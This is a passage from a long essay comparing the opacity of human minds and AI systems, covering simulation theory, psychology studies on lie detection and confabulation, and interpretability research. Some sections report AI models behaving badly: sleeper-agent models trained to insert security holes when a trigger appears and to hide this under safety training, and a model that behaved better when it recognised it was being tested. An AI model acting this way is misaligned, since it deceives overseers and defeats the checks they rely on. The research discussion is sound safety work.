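Someone who simulates another person's mind doesn't need to know how either brain works. Similarly, you can find out what a pocket calculator will display by keying the same sum into another of the same model, without knowing anything about circuits. In the encyclopedia's words, we don't need general information about what makes people tick, because "We just do the ticking for them". But if the second calculator rounds numbers differently, the method gives a wrong answer without any warning. Simulation likewise fails when the other mind works differently in a way the simulator hasn't allowed for.

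Simulation theory therefore explains how people can get along despite being opaque to each other. The owner understands neither his own brain nor the accountant's, but the two work much alike, so he can imagine a situation and use his own reaction to predict hers. He can't do this with a bookkeeping program. He could run a second copy of the program, which would match the first far better than his brain matches the accountant's, but he would have to set up each situation as a test, whereas he can imagine being offered a bribe in a few seconds.

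If people understand each other mostly through a tacit theory rather than by simulation, likeness matters less, because one can learn a theory about a very different creature, as a dog trainer does. Some psychologists combine the two views, including Josef Perner, who at first argued against simulation. The argument from shared human nature holds at least in part on any of these views. A tacit theory that we learned from people, or were born with because it works on people, might well mislead us about a machine.

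### Hill and Bailey on the dangers of unlike minds

Hill is concerned with what the hidden part of a decision might contain, not with how much of the decision is hidden. He takes his example from Nick Bostrom and Luke Muehlhauser, who regard AI as a threat to human survival. They fear that an AI system might fulfill its instructions in some strange way and turn the universe into paper clips. Hill says no human would choose that, however little we know about the brain.

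On this view, it may not help if a machine learns to give plausible reasons after the fact, as people do, because those reasons could hide the parts of its decision process that would have alarmed us.

Hill's less dramatic example is racial discrimination. Zerilli and colleagues note that people are biased too, and suggest compulsory software updates as a counterpart to professionals' continuing education. Hill calls this a powerful reply to the worry that AI will be racist in the ways people are. He worries more that AI will discriminate in new ways and hide it in new ways. If a landlord uses the known tactic of telling a black applicant that the flat has just gone, investigators can catch him by sending a white applicant an hour later. They would have a harder time catching a program that marked applicants down for a combination of facts that nobody had connected with race.

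Hill's claim that human opacity is uniform needs a qualification, because two copies of one program are more alike than any two people. The uniformity that helps us is that the people who decide resemble the people who have to predict them. Hill also allows that his objection could stop applying. If there were only one kind of opaque AI, if it changed as slowly as we do, and if long observation had shown it to be as predictable as people, he thinks there might be no relevant difference left between people and AI. So he does not treat this resemblance as indispensable, since long enough observation could replace it.

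Mark Bailey makes a related case in a 2023 Scientific American essay, *How Can We Trust AI If We Don't Know How It Works*, first published in The Conversation. He thinks that to trust others, we must be able to predict what they will do and expect them to do what they should. In his example, a child runs in front of a self-driving car, which must either hit the child or swerve and perhaps injure its passengers. Most human drivers would instinctively avoid the child, and a human driver could explain the choice afterwards. The car might hit the child instead, and nobody could find out why by examining its trillions of parameters. Bailey says people can largely predict each other because they share the human experience, while AI is alien to us.

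Parts of Bailey's essay are out of date. He wrote that an AI cannot give reasons for its decisions and does not adjust to how others see it, but today's chatbots offer reasons and adjust when a user objects. His claim about shared experience doesn't depend on either point.

Bailey also describes how reliance on machines could stop being a choice. He says the US Department of Defense requires that a person either start any action an AI system recommends or be able to interrupt the system. He doubts that this can last once AI systems act on each other's decisions too fast for people to step in, and warns that we would then have no option but to trust them. We would be as unable to avoid relying on the machines as we are on our own brains, but only because somebody had chosen to install them.

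Stephen Downes replied with a parody, *Why humans can't trust humans*, which repeats Bailey's essay almost word for word with humans in place of AI. In the parody, human brains also have trillions of parameters, nobody can look inside a driver's head to see why he swerved, and the driver's explanation is a rationalization that makes us trust him on false grounds. The parody is effective against Bailey's suggestion that opacity by itself makes AI unpredictable, because people would then be unpredictable too.

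The parody is less effective against the claim about shared experience. In Downes's version, shared experience lets some humans predict each other, but not other humans. That is a fair criticism, since people do misread those whose lives have been very different from their own. But most of the comedy comes from calling other people alien minds, which is funny because they aren't. The parody does better with government, where Downes describes checks and balances as keeping one human "in the loop" on another's decisions. Governments would hardly need checks and balances if a shared nature were enough to make officials trustworthy.

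### The illusion of understanding

Psychologists have tested whether people understand each other's decisions as well as they think they do. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, told about 400 online participants that either a judge or an algorithm assessed a defendant's risk of reoffending. Half of each group rated how well they understood the process, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The other half had to explain the process in detail first, which tends to show people how little they know. Two more experiments of the same size used a recruiter who watched video interviews and a radiologist who read scans. The average ratings were as follows.

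| Decision-maker | Rated without explaining | Rated after explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm for the same task | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm for the same task | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm for the same task | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Participants who had not tried to explain anything felt they understood the judge much better than the algorithm, by 1.39 points. Among those who had tried, the gap was only 0.19. The gap also shrank for the radiologist, from 1.52 to 0.33, and by less for the recruiter, from 1.77 to 0.80.

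Bonezzi and colleagues think the illusion arises because people project their own way of deciding onto other people more than onto algorithms. In a test with another 400 participants, they told some that ordinary people find it rather easy to judge whether a defendant will reoffend, and told the rest that it is very difficult. Everyone rated their understanding of the process before and after trying to explain it. Ratings for the judge fell by 1.38 points among those told the task was easy, but by only 0.48 among those told it was difficult, because they had claimed less understanding to begin with. The message made no significant difference for the algorithm. Participants' ratings of how well they understood their own judgement also correlated more closely with their ratings for the judge (0.76) than with those for the algorithm (0.48).

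In a further experiment with 400 people, some participants first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist. Their ratings then fell by 0.36 points when they tried to explain how a radiologist works, compared with 1.06 points for participants who had not written about the differences. The same exercise had no significant effect on ratings for an algorithm.

People therefore seem to do roughly what simulation theory describes, even when simulation cannot work. Someone who has never learned to read a scan lacks the skill he would need to simulate a radiologist's thinking, yet he feels that he understands her.

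The illusion also affects what people are willing to use. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) ran five preregistered experiments with 2,699 participants. They too found that people overestimate how well they understand a doctor's decisions. This made participants think they understood doctors better than algorithms, which made them more reluctant to use the algorithms. Brief explanations of how an algorithm worked increased their willingness. The researchers then placed search advertisements for an app that detects skin cancer, and Google displayed them 14,013 times. One version said only that the algorithm checked whether moles were cancerous, and about 3.3% of the people who saw it clicked. The other added that the algorithm compared their shape, size and colour with those of cancerous moles, and about 6.4%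 clicked.

Cadario and colleagues welcome this result because medical algorithms often outperform human providers. It is also a little worrying, because a few words about shape and colour nearly doubled the number of clicks, though they would not help anyone foresee when the app will miss a cancer. A feeling of understanding is evidently easy to produce, and it is poor evidence that we understand either machines or people.

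These experiments rule out one defence of the case for shared human nature, that we can tell we understand people better. But they measured how well people felt they understood a procedure, not whether they could predict a decision. The owner may be unable to describe how his accountant reconciles the books and still know that she will refuse a bribe. Judges and radiologists are also hard to simulate, because most people have never done their jobs.

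Our trust in experts need not come from the illusion that we understand them. Young (2022), in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms*, points out that judges compete for many years to reach their position, so we may trust them because their careers suggest that their methods are sound. She adds that a solid record would also give us reason to trust an algorithm. Bonezzi and colleagues conclude that demanding more transparency from algorithms that are more accurate than people may harm society. Young agrees, but stresses that somebody first has to show that the algorithms are more accurate.

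### Liars and job applicants

Studies that compare people's judgements with the facts are a better test, and lie detection is the best-known example. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying, on the spot and without special training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes a later analysis by the same two researchers, in which experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones and the best individual scores were no higher than luck would produce.

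These people were human like the liars and had told lies themselves, but this hardly helped them detect lies. Bond and DePaulo also found that people look more deceptive when they badly want to be believed, so an honest person with a lot at stake may seem to be lying.

The experiments do leave out much of what helps us detect lies in daily life. Bond and DePaulo excluded studies in which the two people already knew each other, and their judges could not check the facts. In a typical experiment half of the statements were lies, which is not true of most conversations. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses the data with attention to this even split. To see why the split matters, suppose, for example, that one statement in twenty is a lie, and that people recognize truths and lies at the rates above. They will be right about 60% of the time, but someone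 who believed everything would be right 95% of the time. Only about 6% of the statements they took for lies would actually be lies. Trusting people by default can therefore work very well even if we are very poor at detecting lies, as long as most of them are telling the truth.

Job interviews test a broader kind of judgement. An interviewer has perhaps an hour to work out what sort of employee an applicant will be. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, reviewed decades of research and concluded that earlier reviews had overstated how well hiring methods predict performance at work. They measured predictive accuracy by correlation, where 0 means that a method predicts nothing and 1 means that it predicts perfectly. Unstructured interviews, in which the interviewer asks whatever they like, scored 0.19, half the earlier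 estimate of 0.38. Structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same planned questions, scored 0.42, the highest of any method reviewed.

A correlation of 0.19 is small. If interview ratings and performance both follow a bell curve, the applicant rated higher of two in an unstructured interview will be the better employee about 56% of the time, compared with about 64% for a structured interview. Both kinds of interview rely on human judgment, so the difference comes from planning the questions. In some workplaces, an unstructured interview may not predict performance at all.

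### Hidden motives and ordinary conduct

These results make it harder to dismiss the objection to Hill that people have done catastrophic things when others gave them power. After meeting Adolf Hitler in September 1938, the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed to be a man who would keep his word. Six months later German troops occupied Prague. Chamberlain had met Hitler and shared a human nature with him, but still misjudged whether he could be trusted. Dictators have done great harm without wanting anything as strange as turning the universe into paper clips.

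Hill's defenders can reply that people are bad at judging hidden motives but good at predicting ordinary conduct, and that most cooperation requires only ordinary conduct. A driver on a country road doesn't know whether the oncoming driver is kind or honest, but he only needs her to stay on her side of the road, and he is right to expect that thousands of times a year. Similarly, the owner mostly needs his accountant to behave as accountants ordinarily do.

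There is good evidence that we judge hidden motives badly, at least in strangers. Evidence that we predict ordinary conduct well is harder to find, although traffic and commerce could hardly work if we predicted it badly. Research on hiring offers some indirect support. In a follow-up article, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) observe that the best methods tend to look at behaviour close to the job itself, for example by having applicants do a piece of the work or describe how they dealt with a past problem. These methods usually do better than measures of general traits. Tests of job knowledge scored 0.40 and samples of work 0.33, compared with 0.21 for conscientiousness and 0.09 for emotional stability.

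General intelligence tests and integrity tests complicate this pattern, because both scored 0.31, almost as high as the work samples. The studies also tested formal selection methods, not the predictions that people make about each other every day. So they support the view that past conduct is a better guide than an impression of someone's character, but they don't show that people predict conduct well without such methods.

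The reply also weakens the case for treating brains as special. The driver expects the oncoming car to stay on its side because cars nearly always do, and that reasoning works whether a person or a computer is steering. If most cooperation depends on people behaving consistently, a machine that behaves consistently could take part without resembling us. Shared human nature would then matter mainly in situations that nobody has seen before.

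Suppose that the bank credits the firm with a million pounds by mistake, which has never happened in the accountant's time there. The owner expects her to report the error. If he is wrong about her, she may keep quiet and hope that the bank doesn't notice, or try to move some of the money to her own account. He can't tell from her face which she would do, but he can be fairly sure that she won't do something senseless, such as spend it all on office supplies. Because he is human too, he has a rough idea of what she might do, including the dishonest possibilities, and he can guard against those by having the bank alert him to large transfers. With a bookkeeping program, he might not know what to guard against. The experiments on lying, hiring and the illusion of understanding didn't test this kind of prediction. Still, knowing roughly what a person might do is a more believable advantage than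 insight into her motives, and it is enough to support the modest version of Hill's claim, that human opacity is safer because we know more about what it can hide.

This advantage is much less reassuring when someone has great power, because we know from our shared nature and a long historical record that rulers sometimes start wars and kill their own citizens. People who have learned from this have tried to limit what any ruler can do alone, rather than rely on anyone's ability to judge a ruler's character. Our experience with powerful people is therefore a poor precedent for giving an AI system similar power on trust.

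## The case that neural networks are easier to inspect than brains

A developer can examine every part of a neural network, which nobody can do with a living brain. Some researchers infer that AI systems will be easier to make safe than people are. Others infer that those who deploy AI systems owe us more transparency than judges or accountants do. Both inferences depend on how much anyone can learn by examining a network.

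### What a developer can do and a brain scientist can't

Suppose an accountant and a bookkeeping program built on a language model have each entered an invoice under March, and the business owner wants to know why. He can ask the accountant, but he can't repeat the question under the same conditions, because she will remember her first answer. The program's developer can read every weight and every number that passed between the layers while the program handled the invoice. The developer can also restore the program to its earlier state and run it again. Language models often vary their answers because they choose at random among the most likely next words, but a developer can fix those choices in advance. If the developer then switches off one unit or changes one word of the invoice, she can attribute any difference in the result to that change.

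Brain scientists have nothing like this. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Steven Byrnes (2023) points out that even a mouse has far too many neurons for anyone to measure and manipulate them all in real time. Neurologists have learned a great deal from patients with brain injuries, but an injury seldom destroys one part cleanly, and nobody can restore the part to check what it did. Law and medical ethics also forbid doing to people most of what developers routinely do to networks.

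However, only those who hold the weights have this access. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of AI models, notes that outsiders often can't see or alter a model's internal activity. If the firm's owner subscribes to his bookkeeping program, he can see no more of its internal activity than of his accountant's brain. He has to rely on the developer, or on an independent examiner to whom the developer gives access.

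### Parents, developers and evolution

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope based an optimistic argument on this access in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. They put the risk that AI will drive humanity extinct at about 1%. In a passage that Byrnes quotes, they imagine that we could observe and modify everything in a human brain, and so calculate which connections to change to get the behaviour we wanted. Since we can't, parents rely on example, reward and punishment, which may not have the intended effect. Yet most people take on the values of their culture and treat others reasonably well. Developers can adjust a network's connections directly, so Belrose and Pope expect them to have far more control than parents do.

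Byrnes accepts that developers have this access but denies that it amounts to understanding. He wrote that he might need decades of work to explain satisfactorily why a language model reliably answers "apple" rather than "banana", whereas an aeroplane's designers could probably find out fairly quickly why it tends to pitch left in thin air. He thinks neither the access nor the lack of understanding is by itself a reason for optimism or pessimism.

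Another critique, *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, says that having the weights is a reason for hope, but that slow progress in interpretability research undermines it. Pope replied in the comments that this missed the point. He and Belrose had called AI systems "white boxes" because training that adjusts a system's internals controls it better than pressure from outside. He said this holds even if the person training the system has no idea how it works.

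Pope is right that control doesn't always require understanding. Engineers trained networks to read handwriting without knowing how the networks would do it. But training corrects only the errors that the measure of success detects. If a bookkeeping program behaved well in every case its developer checked and badly in others, training on the checked cases would have little to correct.

In a 2024 experiment, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Barez and colleagues report that several kinds of standard safety training then failed to remove the behaviour, and one often taught the model to conceal it better. They think the training failed because the models already behaved safely without the trigger. But in follow-up work that year, Hubinger and others from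 the same group could tell whether the bad behaviour was about to appear by applying a linear probe, the simple formula described earlier, to the models' internal activity. Given one case with the trigger and one without, the probe would rank them correctly more than 99% of the time.

Access to the internals therefore helped detect a behaviour that training had failed to remove. That is encouraging, but the researchers had planted the behaviour and knew which cases to test the probe on. Nobody would know which cases to test in a model awaiting release, and the models tested here are now old.

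Byrnes also disputes the comparison with parents. He thinks children grow up kind mainly because evolution gave them drives to fit in, imitate and care about others. He gives parents about as much credit for this as for their children's hearts having four chambers. If he is right, the success of crude methods with children is little evidence that they would work on a system that lacks those drives. Belrose and Pope could give up the comparison and still argue that precise control is better than crude control, but they would lose their evidence that even crude control achieves a lot. Earlier in 2023, Pope had accepted that people have a head start over AI, since we have dealt with each other for millennia and are more likely to share values, but he thought AI might already have roughly caught up.

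The weights of the language models of 2023 didn't change while people used them, so the results of an experiment on a model continued to apply to it. Byrnes expects future AI to learn continually, as people do, in which case the results would apply to an earlier version of the system. Belrose replied that developers could include this learning in their experiments by letting the system learn in different surroundings and observing the results. She denied that the argument depends on AI resembling today's language models. She thought that even if developers could influence a system only through what they told it, they could still run controlled experiments, which would leave them better off than they are with people.

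Byrnes granted that one morning's newspaper would probably change little. He thought the right comparison was with how a person's values may change over years of learning new work. This weakens the advantage of exact repetition, but it hardly makes machines worse than people in this respect, since the accountant also changes over the years and nobody has a saved copy of her from when she was hired.

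### Why easier access might justify stricter demands

In 2022 the philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued that some situations call for a double standard. They were answering Zerilli and colleagues, who want both people and machines to explain their decisions in terms of reasons.

One of their arguments is that when a machine fails because of a technical detail, describing its beliefs and aims won't reveal the fault, so somebody has to explain how its parts work together. For example, if a self-driving car brakes hard for a plastic bag, it helps very little to hear that the car "believed" there was an obstacle. An engineer needs to know whether the fault lies in the camera, the network or the link to the brakes to prevent the next car from doing the same.

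Günther and Kasirzadeh's other argument is that we should require more transparency where more is feasible. Nobody asks a judge how her neurons weighed a burglar's earlier convictions, because neither she nor anyone else could answer. A developer who could find out how a program weighed them doesn't have that excuse. Günther and Kasirzadeh also mention, but don't develop, another possible reason for a double standard, which is that people have a right to privacy that protects them from intrusive inspection and machines don't.

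The argument from malfunctions may not need a double standard for people and machines. If a driver blacks out at the wheel, nobody is satisfied with hearing his reasons, and he goes to a neurologist. The same rule applies to him and the car: a breakdown calls for an explanation of the parts. It will apply more often to machines because their errors more often come from technical faults.

The argument from feasibility is stronger, and it counts against defending deployment by comparison with brains. Our ignorance of brains excuses only ignorance that nobody can remedy. An owner who never opens his firm's ledgers can't excuse himself by saying that he can't see into his accountant's brain either. Likewise, if a company could learn something important about its model at a reasonable cost and hasn't tried, the opacity of brains is no defence.

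But a regulator may be able to get access to a network without being able to understand it. A company that handed over a trillion weights would have disclosed its network completely without explaining how it works. Fair requirements therefore depend on what researchers can learn from the weights.

### A games chip and a worm

In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested how much a scientist with complete access to a system can learn about it using the methods of brain research. They took a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in early Apple and Atari machines, and studied it as if it were an animal's brain. The chip has 3,510 transistors, or electronic switches, and engineers understand it fully. They treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviour.

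Jonas and Kording disabled each of the chip's transistors in turn to see whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while disabling any one of another 1,565 made no difference. Some of the rest stopped only one game, even though they carry out small steps of arithmetic or logic that aren't specific to any game. A careless scientist might have concluded that some of them were dedicated to *Donkey Kong*. Jonas and Kording also tried other methods, such as checking how each transistor's activity varied with the brightness of the screen. They found plenty of patterns, but these didn't meaningfully explain how the chip processes information.

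They meant this as a warning to neuroscientists, but it also applies to neural networks, because they had the kind of access to the chip that developers have to a network. They had complete records, could repeat runs exactly and could alter any part. The comparison is a little unfair to interpretability researchers, who have methods beyond those of brain science. It may also make their prospects look better than they are, because engineers gave the chip a tidy design, and nobody knows whether a trained network contains anything as tidy.

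People often cite the roundworm *C. elegans* for the same purpose. It has 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete map of their wiring in 1986, but nobody can predict the worm's behaviour from the map alone. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated its neurons one at a time and found that activity spread differently from what the map would suggest, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they aren't wired to.

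The worm is weaker evidence than the chip because its map shows which neurons connect, but not how strong each connection is or whether it is excitatory or inhibitory. A neural network's weights include both. Biologists might be able to predict the worm's behavior if they had the information that AI developers already have. Jonas and Kording had all the information about the chip and still lacked a good way to interpret it.

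### One answer, traced step by step

Interpretability researchers have since developed better ways to inspect neural networks. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for tracing a model's computation on a single prompt. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) applied a version of it to Gemma-2-2B, the small Google model also used in the *Stop Demanding* pilot. One of the prompts was "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model should complete with "Austin".

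1. A single unit in a network is hard to interpret, because it may respond to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a stand-in for part of each layer. It does nearly the same job with a larger set of units, only a few of which are active at once. These units are called *features*, and each tends to respond to one recognizable thing.
2. The researchers run the prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. They discard the features that contributed little. In the Dallas example, 42 were left.
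3. They look up the texts that activate each remaining feature most strongly, describe what those texts have in common, and put similar features into groups. One group stands for Texas, although the prompt never mentions Texas.
4. They change the activity of a group to test whether the model really uses it. If the model gets from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas, then suppressing the Texas group should make "Austin" less likely.

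The third step can take a researcher one or two hours for each prompt. Patel and colleagues had another language model do it for about five cents. They wrote 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as the unstated middle step and half with a country. The program found a group for the middle step in 97 of them. In two of the other three, people found suitable features that the program had missed, and in the third, none of the features that remained were suitable. Suppressing the group made the right answer less likely, and doubling the group's activity made that answer more likely, even on prompts that the model had at first got wrong. In an earlier study at Anthropic, researchers replaced a model's activity for Texas with its activity for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

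For questions like these, researchers have something close to a mechanistic understanding of neural networks, but nobody has that kind of understanding of the accountant. Byrnes's guess that it would take decades already looks too pessimistic for questions this simple.

But the figure of 97 in 100 measures only how often the program found a step that researchers already knew to look for, not how much of the computation they can explain. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one model on simple tasks, and that on arithmetic the program's labels were too coarse to capture structure that other researchers had already found.

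They also ran the method on 1,000 prompts from Wikipedia without knowing what they would find. A language model chose ten of the results for people to review, and two of those were interesting. In one, Gemma was given a sentence about a highway that begins to follow "the North" and continued it with "Fork". Features for rivers were active, although the sentence hadn't mentioned water, and the model went on to name the Flathead River. It had apparently planned a few words ahead. This is a real discovery, but it is far from a full account of how a model works. The researchers at Anthropic, who could choose their own examples, reported in 2025 that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

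Other groups are studying larger models and more harmful behaviour. *ADAG* (2026) uses related methods on Llama 3.1 8B, which has about three times as many weights as Gemma-2-2B, and includes cases of harmful medical advice. But Barez and colleagues point out that most current methods explain how a model chose a single token (a word or part of a word), and that behaviour that unfolds over a long answer is much harder to explain. To enter an invoice correctly, for example, a bookkeeping program might read a contract, compare it with a delivery note and write out several steps of reasoning. Explaining how it chose one word would leave most of the decision unexplained.

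### Where developers most need to look inside

Barez and colleagues would generally let developers deploy an AI system without mechanistic understanding once it meets rigorously defined practical thresholds, with exceptions such as high-stakes fields. They think mechanistic analysis is most needed to find intentions that a model's output hides, to confirm that the model lacks some capability, and to provide guarantees that hold beyond the tested inputs. A test can show that a model is able to do something, but a model may fail only because the testers asked in the wrong way.

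A model may also behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested. When Anthropic assessed its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, researchers found internal activity associated with treating a situation as artificial, and suppressed some of it. In some cases, the model then misbehaved more often. This suggests that part of its good behaviour in tests had depended on recognizing them, which would have been hard to establish from its answers alone. An auditor can't similarly suppress an accountant's awareness of being audited.

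That is probably the best argument that access makes machines easier to check than people. But the methods don't always add much in practice. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study of AI agents that examine other models for problems, in which tools that put a model's internal activity into words brought no clear gain. They also observe that many interpretability researchers assume that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, although hardly anyone has tested this.

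The survey leaves open whether developers will always need to look inside a model, since they might not need to if someone could guarantee its safety another way. Researchers haven't agreed on whether this will happen, but Barez and colleagues expect mechanistic analysis to remain indispensable in the near term because it can diagnose failures that behavioural tests miss.

The methods are weakest at some of the tasks for which the survey describes them as most necessary. A researcher can find a harmful mechanism by examining the right part of a model, but she has to account for the whole model to show that it has none. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and finds no mechanism for deception. The mechanism could still be in the other 70%, and it is hard for real teams to tell what share they have examined. Examining more also takes a lot of computation.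 Training one kind of stand-in for a model with nine billion weights can take thousands of hours of processor time, and the survey describes doing the same for the largest models as currently intractable.

Careful work on very small networks can go wrong too. In 2023, researchers explained how networks trained on group theory, a branch of algebra, computed their answers. The next year, other researchers called this explanation incomplete and proposed a different one. In 2025, a third team showed that both explanations were incomplete and offered a broader one that covered them. The networks were doing exact mathematics, so the incomplete explanations can't be blamed on a vague task.

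### Doubts that inspection can certify a model

Some interpretability researchers therefore doubt that their field can certify a model as safe. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that interpretability won't reliably find deceptive AI, and that developers should use it as one safeguard among several. Barez and colleagues largely agree, and warn that a partial analysis can create false confidence. Cadario and colleagues found that a few words about an algorithm made people more willing to use it, so a diagram of a model's internal steps might easily persuade people more than it should.

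Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that qualified experts should certify AI systems by checking the systems' predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, instead of trying to explain black boxes afterwards. They distinguish trust, a feeling of confidence, from reliance, which can be based on consistent, checkable results even if no one understands the system's internals. They still see interpretability as useful for technical analysis of a model.

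They mainly criticize explaining a complicated model with a simpler one, as in the car insurance examples. They argue that if the simpler model matched the complicated one completely, the complicated one would not be a black box and would need no such explanation. If the match is incomplete, the explanation is unfaithful, or at least nobody knows whether it is faithful.

This objection also applies to circuit tracing, which relies on a stand-in. Barez and colleagues agree that a stand-in may contain mechanisms that the original model lacks and omit others that it has. But Afroogh and colleagues ask too much if they mean that only a perfect match can teach us anything. A street map is useful even though it leaves out most of a city. Researchers can also test what they find by interfering with the original model, as they did when they replaced Texas with California. Such a test is evidence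 that a mechanism exists, but not that it is the only one.

Certifying a system by its results would avoid this difficulty, but experts can check only the cases they have. They would still need a reason to expect similar behavior in other cases. If the system might recognize when it is being tested, looking inside it is one of the few ways to find such a reason.

Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state exactly what they examined. For example, researchers should report that they found no mechanism for deception among the connections with the top 10% of influence scores, rather than claim that no such mechanism exists. Such a report on his bookkeeping program would give the owner information he could never get about his accountant. He would still be wise to have the bank alert him to large transfers, because the report would not rule out a mechanism for deception among the other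 connections.

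## Whether people or models can say truthfully why they acted

The owner of the small firm can't look inside his accountant's brain, but he can ask her why she entered an invoice under March. Altman relied on something like this in Geneva when he said that Thompson can explain why he thinks something. This helps his argument only if people's explanations are true often enough to be worth asking for, and a model's explanations are about as good. Psychologists have tested people's explanations for decades. AI researchers now test models' explanations too, sometimes with very similar experiments.

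### Reasons that people make up

Someone who sincerely gives a false account of why they did something is *confabulating*. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, gathered the classic evidence that healthy people do this. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have made a difference, nearly everyone said no.

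In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words, some of which the researchers had chosen to prompt a particular answer later. Learning "ocean" with "moon", for example, was supposed to make students think of Tide when they were asked to name a detergent. Eight such pairs raised the share of expected answers from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students still remembered the pairs, but they hardly ever gave them as a reason for their answers. They said Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

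Nisbett and Wilson also cite an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other, and people had to tie them together. Most did not think of tying a weight to one cord and swinging it. After several minutes Maier casually set a cord moving, and people then typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third of them mentioned the moving cord, even when he pressed them. Some people had first seen a different hint, a weight twirling on a cord, which Maier had found did not help. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the moving cord had played any part.

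Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions much as an outsider would, by working out what would plausibly lead to that kind of choice. They describe another study that supports this. Women read a long file on a job applicant in which the researchers had varied five facts, such as whether she was good-looking and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated her and said how each fact had affected their ratings. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would affect their own ratings.

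Having made the judgement themselves gave the readers no visible advantage in explaining it. For ratings of the applicant's intelligence, the readers' reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the real effects, and the outsiders' guesses had a correlation of 0.98. For ratings of how likeable, sympathetic and flexible she was, the readers' reports were very inaccurate, with correlations between −0.31 and 0.14, and the outsiders' guesses were about as inaccurate.

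The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga found a more dramatic kind of confabulation in patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to control epilepsy. *A Divided Mind* (LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga, 1977) describes how to show something to only one half. The patient stares at a dot, and a picture or word appears to one side of it for a little over a tenth of a second, so that only the opposite half of the brain receives it. Weber State University's *An Experiment with a Split-Brain Subject* summarizes the best-known test. The left half of a patient's brain saw a chicken's claw, and the right half saw a snow scene. The patient then pointed to related pictures, choosing a chicken with the right hand and a shovel with the left. Only the left half could speak, and it had not seen the snow scene. Asked about the shovel, the patient immediately said that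 you need one to clean out the chicken shed.

Few people have had this operation, so generalizing from them is risky. LeDoux and colleagues give a similar warning about their patient P.S., a boy whose right hemisphere understood language unusually well and could answer questions by arranging Scrabble letters. When they asked that hemisphere what job he would pick, he spelled "automobile race", but in speech he said he would be a draftsman. They present his case as evidence of what can exist in a brain, not necessarily of what normally exists.

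Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, produced confabulation in people with intact brains. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Three times per participant, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had *not* chosen, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants immediately noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%). Counting those who later said they had noticed something, the figure was no more than 26%. Raters who didn't know which photographs had been swapped found the reasons for the wrong face just as detailed, confident and emotional as the reasons for the right one. Some participants cited features that only the wrong face had. The same research group later got similar results with tastes and smells,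 even when the choice was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

### What people can report correctly

These experiments don't show that people never know why they act, and Nisbett and Wilson did not claim this. They had deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong. They also acknowledged that some participants might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that other causes the participants mentioned might have mattered more. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, called Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective and argued that participants' ideas about what the experimenters wanted could explain the new results. Other critics reanalysed the study of the job applicant and found clear evidence that people did have some access to their own thinking.

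*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a more basic objection, that the stocking study tested whether people knew the *causes* of their decision, not whether they could observe themselves deciding. A shopper may know that she compared the stockings and chose a pair without knowing that its position influenced her. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it helps the owner of the firm less, because when he asks the accountant why she did something, he usually wants to know the cause.

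The experiments cast little doubt on people's accounts of deliberate, step-by-step reasoning. Somebody who adds a column of figures in her head can usually tell you which she added first and where she carried a one. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon studied people who reported their thoughts while working on a problem, and called such reports "a rich source of data" in a passage that *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* quotes. Even Nisbett and Wilson allowed that people can correctly explain their actions when they follow an explicit rule, such as stopping because the light has changed.

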